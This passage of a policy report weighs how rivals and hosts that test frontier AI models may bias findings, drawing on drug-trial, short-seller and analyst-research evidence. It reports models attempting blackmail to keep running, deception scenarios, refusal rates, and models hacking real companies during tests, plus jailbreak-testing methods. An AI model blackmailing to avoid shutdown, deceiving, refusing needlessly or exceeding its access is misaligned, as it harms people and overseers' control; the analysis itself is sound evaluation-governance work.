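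A sponsor can get a favourable result from accurate measurements, for example through the doses it compares. Heres and colleagues thought that most of the problems they found were subtle and were not meant to mislead. Dosing was one of the clearest problems. Studies in the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone (Risperdal) worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses caused more side effects without working any better. Its manufacturer's trials used 2 to 6 milligrams, but competitors' trials consistently allowed more, in some cases up to 12. Other trials capped olanzapine (Zyprexa) at 15 milligrams, although 20 was its most effective dose.

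The choice of patients can have the same effect. Including people who had already failed to respond to the older drug would put that drug at a disadvantage, but reports seldom said whether a trial had excluded them. Some trials counted the sponsor's drug as equivalent if it had little more than 60% of its competitor's effect. Some reports described favourable results at length and gave unfavourable ones a sentence at the end. Companies also presented the same trial at several conferences under different lead authors, which made one piece of evidence look like several.

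Oostrom puts more weight on what happens after a trial. The doses, lengths and patient characteristics she could observe explained only about 4% of the sponsorship effect, though with wide uncertainty, and publication seems to have mattered much more. Trials were more likely to be published when a manufacturer's own drug did well, while results for drugs without a sponsor in the trial made little difference. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in her data, which suggests that companies and researchers ran about four trials for every one that readers could see. When she used copies of the unpublished trials she had found to stand in for the missing ones, the sponsorship effect fell by 50% to 90%, depending on how many trials she assumed were missing.

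Her calculation assumes that the hidden trials resemble the unpublished ones she found, which nobody can check. She also had no data on some aspects of design, such as how closely doctors monitored their patients. Her evidence on publication is still stronger than the evidence on design from Heres and colleagues, who acknowledged that they could not prove any flaw they listed had changed a result.

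Sponsors can select results because they usually control the data. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in The Lancet. Academic authors entered the data without help from the sponsor or a contractor in only one of them.

A company that tests a frontier model makes similar choices:

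| Choice | In a drug trial | In a test of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Dose or settings | Give the competing drug at a dose that is too high or too low | Give one model more computing time, better tools or fewer safeguards than another |
| Patients or prompts | Enrol patients who suit the sponsor's drug | Keep the prompts that worked and drop the rest |
| Comparison | Choose a weak competing drug | Choose weaker models that are likely to fail, or stronger ones that are likely to succeed |
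| Outcome | Emphasise the measure with the best result | Decide what counts as a dangerous answer after reading the answers |
| Publication | Leave unfavourable trials unpublished | Report the successful attempt and leave out the failures |

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so what testers find depends partly on how many times they try it. Suppose a prompt produces a dangerous answer 1% of the time. A rival who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer and can truthfully report that the model gave it. A developer who tries it ten times has a 90% chance of seeing none and can truthfully report that it could not reproduce the problem. Both reports would be misleading without the number of attempts, so a submission should include it. Unwanted results are also easier to hide in AI testing than in drug research. A late-stage drug trial costs about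 $35 million on average, according to figures Oostrom cites, which limits how many even a large company can run and hide, while a team testing a model can discard hundreds of failed prompts in an afternoon.

How alarming a finding looks depends on which weaker models the tester uses for comparison. If none of them can do what the tested model did, the flaw seems to create a new danger. A rival can make this more likely by choosing old models or giving them only one try, while a developer has an incentive to show that weaker models can do the same thing. Anthropic ran its own comparison in June, and the result depends on how many attempts and how much guidance it gave each model.

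### Short sellers

Activist short sellers borrow a company's shares, sell them and publish a report arguing that the price should fall, hoping to buy the shares back for less. Like a rival, they profit from bad news about the company. In *Responding to Activist Short Sellers*, Brendel and Ryans (2021) collected 351 of these reports on US-listed companies from 1996 to 2018, and 54% alleged securities fraud. From the day before a report to 60 days after it, the target's shares lost an average of 17% beyond what Brendel and Ryans would otherwise have expected.

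A fall of that size shows that investors believed the reports, but the reports may still have been false. BSIC's *Activist Short Sellers* (2023), an article from a student investment club at Bocconi University, cites a study of 159 fraud allegations, of which only 30% were confirmed. This figure is second-hand, and it doesn't mean that the other 70% were false, because an allegation can also go unconfirmed for lack of an investigation or of proof.

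A company's denial is not much help in telling which reports are false. Brendel and Ryans found that companies publicly denied 28% of the reports in their sample, and they found no case in which a company simply admitted the allegations were right. In August 2019, the analyst Harry Markopolos accused General Electric of accounting fraud, and its shares fell 11% in a day. The company issued a rebuttal and the price recovered. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated anyway and found violations related to issues Markopolos had raised. In December 2020, General Electric agreed to pay $200 million. Companies that responded to a report by hiring outside lawyers to investigate were later more likely to face SEC enforcement or lose their stock exchange listing.

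Researchers disagree about how often short sellers manipulate the market. Brendel and Ryans explain that, in theory, a short seller who publishes repeatedly should mostly tell the truth to build a reputation, and occasionally exploit it with a false report. In *Short and Distort*, Joshua Mitts found evidence that pseudonymous authors published distorted reports and profited from the temporary fall in price. Block (2022), who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters and so has an obvious interest in the answer, replied that Mitts's own data showed investors largely regarded such articles as correct, and accused Mitts of undisclosed conflicts of interest. In Brendel and Ryans's sample, anonymous reports led to much the same outcomes as signed ones, but the sample included only short sellers who had published more than once and so had some reputation to protect.

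In *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas used another test for manipulation. If a short seller spreads false news for a quick profit, the share price should fall and then rebound, and the short seller should buy shares before the rebound. In a third of the fraud campaigns they studied, the price did fall and rebound within five days. But the rebounds did not last, and those targets performed as badly in the long run as targets without a rebound. They also found no systematic sign of short sellers rushing to buy. They concluded that activists generally expose real problems.

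They also found that the companies short sellers had bet against most heavily before a report did 25 percentage points worse over the following year than those with the lightest betting, and were more likely to restate their accounts or face shareholder lawsuits. In these cases a larger financial stake was a sign of better evidence. Short selling is expensive and risky, so people generally bet heavily only when they think they have found something wrong.

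A rival's stake does not provide the same information as a short seller's, because it exists before the test begins. A company that sells a competing model gains from the developer's trouble whether its researchers found a serious flaw or a trivial one, and it has staked nothing on being right. Short sellers also publish under securities law, which makes lying risky, and outsiders can compare their past reports with what happened later. A company that phones an official usually leaves no public record to check. The fairly good record of repeat short sellers is therefore a reason to accept named submissions from interested parties, with penalties for false statements, but it is a poor guide to the reliability of private warnings.

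### When biased parties bring out the truth

Courts rely on evidence from people who want to win. Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied when this is reasonable in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. In their model, parties can withhold facts but can prove whatever they reveal to a decision-maker. They found that one biased party may be enough if the decision-maker is sceptical, knows what the party wants and knows which facts matter.

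Suppose a rival wants the regulator to think a flaw is serious, and can either prove how serious it is on a scale from 0 to 10 or withhold the score. A rival with a 10 will show it, so a regulator who sees no score can rule out 10. A rival with a 9 then does better by showing it than by letting the regulator assume something lower. The same reasoning applies to 8, 7 and so on down the scale, until the regulator can treat a missing score as a zero. By assuming that anything withheld would have hurt the rival's case, the regulator learns the true score even though the rival wanted to exaggerate it.

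A regulator without that knowledge may still reach the right decision if the parties want opposite outcomes. If a rival exaggerates a flaw, the developer has a reason to produce the missing evidence, and if the developer plays it down, the rival has a reason to respond. But Milgrom and Roberts doubted the common belief that competition between interested parties always brings out the facts. If the parties' interests are not sufficiently opposed, a decision-maker who is poorly informed or too trusting can still go wrong, however many parties come forward.

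Several of these conditions were missing in June. A developer has to see an accusation before it can answer it, and Anthropic had to guess which finding had led to the order. The other companies that called officials may not have provided any opposition either, since rivals who benefit from the same restriction may reinforce one another and have no reason to point out each other's omissions. Amazon's interests were mixed, so officials could not easily tell which omissions to suspect.

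Some findings are also hard to prove. A regulator with access to the same version of the model can check a record of prompts and answers, but it cannot check in the same way whether a skilled attacker could turn a minor bypass into a serious one, which was the administration's main concern about Fable 5. The theory also assumes that the parties already have the relevant facts and only have to decide whether to share them. Testers have to search for those facts, and a rival has little reason to look for evidence that the developer's safeguards work.

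Regulators may not be sceptical enough when testers leave results out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player held private information and chose whether to disclose it. Players disclosed only what helped them, and many recipients underestimated how bad the withheld information was unless they got repeated feedback. Officials who decide whether to restrict a frontier model may not get such feedback, because they rarely face the same decision twice and may never learn whether they were right.

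### What a rival's report is worth

None of these studies measured how often an AI company raises a false alarm about a competitor's model. Oostrom could isolate the sponsor's influence because researchers had tested the same drugs repeatedly under different funding, often over decades. Frontier models change every few months, and companies publish few tests of each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic set a useful precedent when they agreed to test each other's models, but a single exchange is not enough to estimate an error rate.

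A drug trial estimates an average effect across many patients, so hidden failures make the published average wrong. A jailbreak report is true if the jailbreak worked once, even if a hundred other attempts failed, though the failures matter for judging how easily an attacker could repeat it. Selective reporting in AI is therefore more likely to mislead readers about how serious a flaw is than about whether it exists. The drug studies also mostly concern companies that wanted their own product to look good, so they are a closer guide to developers, and to hosts and investors with reasons to keep quiet, than to rivals who raise an alarm.

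An invented example shows how much a tester's false-alarm rate can matter. Of 4,000 models, 200 (5%) have a serious flaw. Any competent tester catches 180 of these (90%). A neutral tester also wrongly flags 190 (5%) of the 3,800 sound models. When the neutral tester reports a flaw, the chance that it is real is 180 out of 370, or about 49%.

Suppose a rival catches the same 180 flaws but also wrongly flags 30% of the sound models, or 1,140 of them. The chance that one of its reports is right is 180 out of 1,320, or about 14%. That is almost three times the original 5%, so the report is well worth following up, though it is still probably wrong.

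An honest tester can have a false-alarm rate of 30%. Suppose the rival is as careful as the neutral tester, but tries seven versions of the test and reports a flaw if any version shows one. If each version has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 30%. The rival would also catch almost every real flaw, but this raises the chance that its report is right only slightly, to about 15%.

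The regulator needs someone without a stake in the result to repeat the test. Suppose this neutral tester examines all 1,320 models that the rival reported as having a serious flaw. It confirms 162 of the 180 real flaws and repeats 57 of the 1,140 false alarms, so a flaw that both testers report is real in 162 out of 219 cases, or about 74%. If the neutral tester finds nothing, the chance that the model has a serious flaw falls to less than 2%.

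| Evidence | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|
| No report | 5% |
| Report from a neutral tester | 49% |
| Report from a rival | 14% |
| Reports from two rivals working independently | 32% |
| Rival's report, then a neutral reproduction that finds the flaw | 74% |
| Rival's report, then a neutral reproduction that finds nothing | Under 2% |

The 32% applies only if the second rival ran its own test, and the 74% only if the neutral tester does not make the same mistake as the rival. Suppose half of the rival's false alarms are about things the model really did, but that any weaker model could also do. A neutral tester who repeats the same prompts will see the same answers and confirm all 570 of these, along with about 29 of the other false alarms. A confirmed report would then be right only about 21% of the time. With Fable 5, Anthropic and Amazon agreed on what the model had produced,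 so running the prompts again would have settled very little. A neutral tester would have had to give the same tasks to weaker models and try to get something more dangerous out of Fable 5 with the same method.

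## Arranging tests by rivals and hosts in advance

A tester can bias a result by choosing how many attempts to make and which models to compare against. The developer and the tester can agree on both before testing starts, when neither knows which choice will favour it. As far as outsiders know, Amazon and Anthropic had no such agreement for Amazon's tests of Fable 5, and much of the later argument was about points that a short agreement could have settled.

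### What to agree

The agreement should list the systems that the model may access. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests. When Meta told one of its models to attack a fictitious company, the model broke into a real one whose website used the same name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Meta said that Irregular, a contractor helping to run the tests, had wrongly given the model internet access, and Anthropic blamed the same misconfiguration for three cases of its own. A source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said instead that the internet access was deliberate, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side expected something different. On either account, the parties needed a written statement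 of what the model could access and who would stop the test.

The right kind of access depends on the test. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes its members' practice. Evaluators repeating a developer's own tests may need a nearly identical version of the model, with the exact prompts and scoring rules. Those looking for dangerous capabilities may need a version with little safety training, while those attacking the safeguards need them in place. The Forum also advises developers to share only the minimum information necessary, which is sensible for security but also convenient for its members.

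A rival should rarely get more access than a paying customer has. Ehsan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that privileged access shows a competitor the model's capabilities, guardrails and failure modes. If a test needs a version without safeguards, a government institute or another neutral body is usually a better choice.

Every result should come with a record of which safeguards were on. With its classifiers off, a model may give dangerous answers that customers couldn't get, and a model whose safeguards block a request may still be able to answer it. Testing both with and without safeguards would have given officials and Anthropic some common ground in the dispute over Fable 5.

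The developer should see a draft and have a fixed time to correct factual errors, but the tester should decide what the report concludes. When the research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 assessment of whether its models might sabotage people's work, Anthropic gave it both the full and redacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the cuts hid anything that mattered (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic (2025) also included METR's review with its published assessment.

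The parties should choose a publication date before they know the results. They may need to postpone it if the developer has not yet fixed a flaw that attackers could use, but neither side should have a veto.

The developer and tester also need a rule on when the tester may go to a regulator. Under one workable rule, the tester reports ordinary flaws to the developer first, but tells the developer and the regulator at the same time if a finding crosses a severity threshold that the developer and tester agreed on in advance. No confidentiality clause should be able to block a report altogether. In American securities law, SEC Rule 21F-17 similarly forbids anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the commission about a possible violation.

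### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025. OpenAI (2025) ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic ran its tests on the same four OpenAI models in June and July, according to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, so the results are better evidence of how the models tended to behave than of how well the finished products were protected.

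| Test | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Jailbreaks, using 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each | OpenAI | Both companies' reasoning models mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models declined up to 70%; o3 gave more correct answers but also more false ones |
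| 13 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, run 100 times each | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 deceived least; there was almost no difference between the companies |
| Simulated users seeking help with drug synthesis, bioweapons or terrorism | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing to help than o3 or the Claude models |
| Inappropriate refusals in extreme cases | Anthropic | About 4% for o3 and under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
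| Scenarios in which blackmail would keep the model running | Anthropic | Models from both companies attempted it |

Anthropic's tests relied heavily on automation. Claude-based agents generated thousands of simulated conversations, and an investigator agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of about 100 turns each on every model. Overall, Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, a finding that went against its commercial interest.

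The jailbreak test shows how easily a competent tester can be unfair to a rival. OpenAI's automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly behind o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the answers marked as failures and concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap. The grader tended to mark tactful refusals as failures, and did so more often with Claude. OpenAI published the correction, but a less careful company could have published the original scores without falsifying anything. A developer should therefore receive its own model's answers along with the grades.

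Each company's methods also affected how the other's models did. One of OpenAI's tests measured whether a user could talk a model out of its standing instructions, using prompts that people had discovered while attacking OpenAI's own models. OpenAI said it had expected Claude to do well because the prompts targeted different models. Almost all of its deception scenarios had a similar origin. Anthropic's set-up, in contrast, probably made OpenAI's models do worse. Most of its tests ran the models in a way that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage, and some used a feature that OpenAI did not offer to outside customers. Anthropic also used Claude to summarise and score many of the results.

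Both companies acknowledged these problems and warned that their scenarios were artificial. OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had better access to them. It is less clear how much either company could correct in the other's draft.

The exchange was also fairly safe for both companies. According to SQ Magazine, the tests took place before the launch of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. By the time OpenAI published its findings on 27 August, it had released GPT-5 and could say that the new model improved on several of the weaknesses Anthropic had found. A bad result for a newly launched flagship would have been a much harder test of the arrangement.

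### The second agreement

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a more formal agreement to test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks, and 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary, gives the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company access to the other's commercially available models but not to unreleased ones. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

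The talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned them for unknown reasons, according to Ehsan, who relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting. He suggests that liability is a serious obstacle. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said that the liability "would be enormous" if a developer released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. A company that agrees to testing accumulates written warnings that a plaintiff can later use, and it can avoid this by refusing. Ehsan concludes that such testing almost certainly cannot remain voluntary. That is plausible, although the 2025 exchange was voluntary.

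Even if the companies had signed, the agreement would have left a large gap, because a rival that can test only released models finds a flaw only when customers, and possibly attackers, already have the model, as Amazon did with Fable 5. Neutral testers would still have to do most of the testing before release.

### When rivals go easy on each other

Two companies that test each other repeatedly have a reason to be lenient. A harsh report invites a harsh one in return and may encourage regulation that hurts both. Fear of liability strengthens this incentive, since each company can spare the other an awkward written warning.

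Before 2002, accountancy had a system like this, in which large American audit firms reviewed each other's quality controls. Deloitte & Touche's clean review of Arthur Andersen came out in January 2002, a month after Andersen's audit client Enron went bankrupt. Later that year, Congress created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Still, in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (2005), Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found that audit firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after critical ones, which suggests that clients found the reviews informative.

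In AI, a tester may also have a reason to be harsh. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research group GovAI, explains that some developers' safety policies allow them to weaken their own protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. A developer with such a policy can benefit from finding that a rival's safeguards are poor. The study warns that companies may misjudge a competitor's model and that standards could then fall across the industry, suddenly or in small steps that nobody notices. A regulator reading a cross-test should therefore check whether either company's policy depends on the other's safeguards.

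The best check on leniency is for a neutral body to rerun a random sample of the tests. Suppose the rivals ran 200 tests and softened 20. If the neutral body reruns 20 tests chosen at random, it has about an 89% chance of including at least one softened test. It should choose the sample only after the companies have handed in their results, so that they cannot be careful with those tests alone. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors usually repeat results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repeating these helps to find errors, but softened tests are more likely to be among the reassuring results, so the sample has to include those too.

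The neutral body also has to run each test enough times to distinguish a real difference from chance. If a rival reported deception in 5 of 100 runs and the neutral body found it in 15 of 100, chance alone would produce a gap that large only a few times in a hundred. With ten runs each, the same rates would typically produce zero or one case against one or two, a difference that chance could easily explain. OpenAI's 100 runs per scenario would have been enough for a useful check.

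Rerunning a friendly rival's tests cannot reveal the tests it chose not to run, so the neutral body should add some of its own. It should also compare how many attempts each company made when testing its own models with how many it made when testing the rival's. If outsiders keep finding serious flaws soon after a clean cross-test, the testers were either lenient or not very good, and a regulator should give their next clean result less weight.

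### Contracts that block testing

Some contracts bar rivals from testing a product or from publishing the results. In 1983, David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, helped publish a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's performed badly. Oracle then added a term to its licence that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies did the same, and these terms became known as DeWitt clauses.

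In 2003, a New York court ruled against one version of the DeWitt clause. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, had told customers that they could not publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. Eliot Spitzer, the state's attorney general, sued, and the court found the wording deceptive. The ruling did not abolish DeWitt clauses, and a business that has negotiated its contract may find one harder to escape than a consumer who bought packaged software.

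The large cloud companies have taken a more open approach. The 2025 terms of Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud allowed customers to publish benchmarks of their services if the customers included everything needed to repeat the test and let the cloud company benchmark the customers' products in return. Microsoft required customers with competing services to waive their own restrictions on benchmarking. These conditions suit cross-testing because a company cannot publish tests of a rival while forbidding the rival to test it. Customers who use a developer's model through a host may still face obstacles, though, because they may also have to accept the developer's terms.

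AI developers mostly restrict competing uses instead. OpenAI and Google forbid customers to use their services or outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms go further by forbidding customers to use its services to build a competing product. These bans are mainly meant to prevent distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. But a rival that tests a model nearly always learns something it could use in its own product, so a broad ban can also cover honest testing.

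Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in the summer of 2025, within weeks of the cross-tests, for breaking its terms of service. Wired reported that Anthropic objected to OpenAI's technical staff using its coding tools but promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard practice in the industry. Anthropic's distinction between these uses was reasonable, but Anthropic set it unilaterally and could have changed it.

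A testing agreement should therefore override the standard terms in writing. It should allow the tester to send adversarial prompts in bulk without having its accounts suspended for it, and to publish the results. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed similar protection for independent researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). In return, the tester should agree not to train on the model's answers and to delete them by a set date. A query limit, with a log that a third party can inspect, would make distillation harder to hide.

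### An information barrier for hosts

A host can keep its testers apart from the people who build and sell models, since a promise to keep its interests out of its tests is not enough. Investment banks had to set up a similar barrier in 2003, after Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, found emails in which Merrill Lynch's analysts privately disparaged shares they were recommending to the public. Banks had been using favourable research to win business from the companies it covered.

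Ten banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion, including more than $400 million for independent research that they had to offer their customers. They also had to separate their analysts from their investment bankers, both physically and in the chain of command. Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay or which companies analysts covered, analysts could no longer help pitch for business, and a compliance officer had to attend many of the conversations between the two groups.

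A host that tests other developers' models could build a similar barrier in five steps:

1. Set up a testing team that reports to the head of security or risk. Nobody who builds or sells the host's own model should choose its tests or edit its findings.
2. Forbid the team to use customers' traffic. It should work from test accounts with prompts it wrote itself, because customers did not agree to become evidence and an outsider could not repeat a test that used their private data.
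3. Log every query to the model and every time someone opens the results. Someone outside the team should keep the log, and the developer and the regulator should be able to have it inspected if they suspect a leak.
4. Keep the testers' pay independent of sales of the host's own model and of the value of its stake in the developer. Bonuses should not depend on the number of flaws they find either, since that would reward exaggeration.
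5. Name one person who may take findings to the government, and have that person record each contact. Other executives who hear about a finding should refer officials to that person.

The fifth step would have made the most difference in June. Officials would have received Amazon's finding from someone whose job was to explain the evidence rather than from the chief executive, and there would have been a record of what they were told.

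A chief executive answers for all of the host's interests and so oversees staff on both sides of any barrier. The named contact therefore needs the authority to submit a finding, or decline to, without the chief executive's approval, and should tell the regulator about any attempt to interfere.

Studies of the 2003 settlement give some reason to think barriers work. *Buys, Holds, and Sells* (Barber, Lehavy, McNichols and Trueman, 2006) found that the share of "buy" recommendations fell from 74% in mid-2000 to 42% in June 2003, while "sell" recommendations rose from 2% to 17%. The settlement cannot explain most of that change, which began long before it, during a falling market and while other rules were also getting stricter.

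Comparisons between analysts are better evidence. Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, studied analysts whose banks did business with the companies they covered. After the reforms, these analysts were no more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Recommendations overall also became less informative. A host's tests may become less informative too if the testers never talk to the engineers who run the model, because they may misunderstand what they find.

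In *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) compared banks that had signed the settlement with banks that had not. Bias fell substantially at the banks that had signed, which regulators had punished, but remained strong at the others, even though new industry rules applied to them too. The punished banks had paid large sums and knew that regulators were watching, so the barrier itself may account for only part of their improvement. A host that sets up a barrier voluntarily is more like the unpunished banks, and a regulator should not give the barrier much credit unless an outsider inspects it and the host loses something if it fails.

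### What competition law lets rivals share

American and European competition law forbids rivals to make agreements that restrict competition, and exchanging sensitive commercial information can be evidence of such an agreement. The clearest examples of sensitive information are prices, customers and launch dates, and rivals do not need to share any of these to test each other's models. The tester has to share its prompts, the model's answers and its opinion of how serious a flaw is, and most of this concerns a product that anyone can buy. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise competition concerns, and a report about a jailbreak is quite similar.

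OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use the Frontier Model Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption anyway, covering information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to steal data.

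Lehane is probably right about exchanging test results, but the risk is greater if the companies also agree on how to respond to them. A joint decision to delay a launch, or to withhold a finding from the public, could restrict competition even if everyone involved believed it was safer. Tests of unreleased models are also more sensitive, because a rival learns what the developer plans to release and roughly when.

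Technical cooperation between competitors can amount to a cartel. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. AI companies would be doing something very similar if they used cross-tests to settle on the weakest safeguards they could all accept. Each company is therefore safer deciding on its own how to respond to a finding and recording its reasons.

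## Deciding whether interested parties may submit findings

A testing agreement binds only the companies that sign it. A rival, host or customer that hasn't signed one may still find a flaw and report it to the government, as Amazon did. A regulator should decide in advance how it will treat such reports. It could reject reports from interested parties, accept them only as tips that start a neutral inquiry, accept them as evidence under certain conditions, or treat them like anyone else's.

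### The four options

Barring interested parties from submitting findings would remove a company's incentive to file malicious complaints to get a competitor's model withdrawn, and officials would not have to guess at its motives. The neutral bodies that would evaluate models instead are skilled. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours in April 2026. The institute also developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days.

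Amazon's researchers found a gap that remained after all the pre-release testing. Excluding interested parties would also remove most of the people who know these models well, since rivals, hosts, investors, security firms and many customers all have money at stake. The developer has more at stake than any of them, but a regulator cannot exclude it because the developer has to answer the accusation. The regulator would therefore hear mostly from the company with the most reason to play down a flaw.

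The reporter's motive matters much less if the regulator treats reports only as tips, because it then acts on evidence that its own testers produced. CNAS proposes a similar arrangement, in which CAISI and the NSA would run a standing process to take in jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test the attack on other companies' models and rate the risk before the government responds. The proposal does not distinguish between reporters with and without a commercial interest.

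The main drawback of accepting rivals' reports is the time neutral testers would spend checking them. Using the invented false-alarm figures from earlier, they would have to check about seven reports from rivals to find one real flaw, compared with about two from neutral testers. They would also waste effort if they ignored the reporter's records and started again. A rival that can only send tips can still choose which developer gets examined. If every tip is about one developer, that developer will look worse than the others simply because nobody examined the others. Trying each attack on several companies' models, as CNAS suggests, reduces this problem.

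A regulator can accept a report as evidence on condition that the party submitting it gives its name, declares its interests, hands over its records and faces penalties for lying. The regulator could then use everything the party knows and rely on its tests where they hold up. These conditions take time to meet, and they suit large companies with legal departments better than a lone researcher. The regulator can treat an urgent warning as a tip on the first day and as evidence once the conditions are met.

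Equal treatment has a good record in software security. Google's Project Zero team has looked for flaws in products from Apple, Microsoft and other competitors since 2014, and it normally gives them 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. People can check whether a flaw is real without knowing why Google looked for it, and a dangerous jailbreak is no less dangerous because a rival found it.

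A report of a software bug usually leads to a repair. The body that coordinates the repair cannot take the product off the market, so a malicious report does little more than embarrass the vendor. A competitor has far more to gain from reporting a frontier model to a regulator that can withdraw it, and the seriousness of a jailbreak is harder to check than the existence of a bug. Companies do exploit official procedures when the reward is large enough. Drug companies, for example, have used petitions to delay cheaper competitors.

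The best rule therefore depends on what the recipient can do. Anyone should be able to send a finding to a body that only arranges repairs. A regulator that can restrict a model should also accept tips from anyone, but it should use an interested party's tests as evidence for a restriction only if that party meets the conditions.

### Why a ban is difficult in the United States

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and a company exercises that right when it warns an official about a competitor's product. Antitrust law accommodates this right through the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. In the first, railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers. The Court held that seeking government action does not break antitrust law, even if the only purpose is to destroy competitors. It later confirmed that the protection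 covers petitions to agencies and courts as well as legislatures.

The protection does not extend to a sham. The Court explained how to recognise one in *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993). A Palm Springs resort hotel rented videodiscs to its guests. Eight film studios, which sold films to hotels by cable, sued it for copyright infringement and lost. The hotel argued that their lawsuit had been a cover for an attempt to suppress competition.

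The Supreme Court ruled for the studios and set a test with two parts:

1. The lawsuit must be objectively baseless, which means that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to succeed.
2. If it is baseless, the court may examine the motive. It then asks whether the lawsuit concealed an attempt to harm a competitor through the process itself, rather than through the outcome.

A rival may report a flaw because it wants the regulator to withdraw a model, but it abuses the process if it files one hopeless complaint after another to keep the developer's engineers and lawyers busy. A court considers whether a complainant had that kind of motive only after finding the complaint baseless. In Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures, other courts had accepted claims like the film studios', so the studios' case was not baseless and the hotel they sued could not demand evidence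 of their motives. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in a separate opinion that "we may presume that every litigant intends harm to his adversary."

The test would protect nearly every report that contains a real finding. The Court treats a successful lawsuit as reasonable by definition. If the same reasoning applies to agency reports, a developer could hardly call a report that had persuaded the government to act a sham. But the 1993 case involved a single lawsuit, and some appeals courts look at the overall pattern when a company has filed a long series of complaints.

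Noerr-Pennington is a defence against antitrust claims, and it does not oblige anyone to listen. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment gives people no right to make officials listen or respond. A law that punished companies for reporting a competitor's model would therefore probably fail, while an agency that declined to use such reports as evidence would face much less legal risk. The agency could not stop a company from going to other officials. Jassy took Amazon's finding to the White House and the Treasury, and the Commerce Department issued the order.

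Conditions on submissions from interested parties are easier to defend than a ban. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required lobbyists to disclose who was paying them. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime, punishable in most cases by up to five years in prison.

Formal procedures may also weaken companies' immunity from antitrust liability for lying to the government. The Supreme Court has said that misrepresentations "condoned in the political arena" are not immune in proceedings where an official or judge decides a case on evidence, though in 1993 it left open how far a company could be liable for them. A false claim looks more like evidence, and less like politics, when a company makes it in a written submission under published rules rather than in a phone call to a cabinet secretary. That gives regulators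 another reason to receive such reports through formal procedures instead of private calls.

### Channels for reporting an AI model

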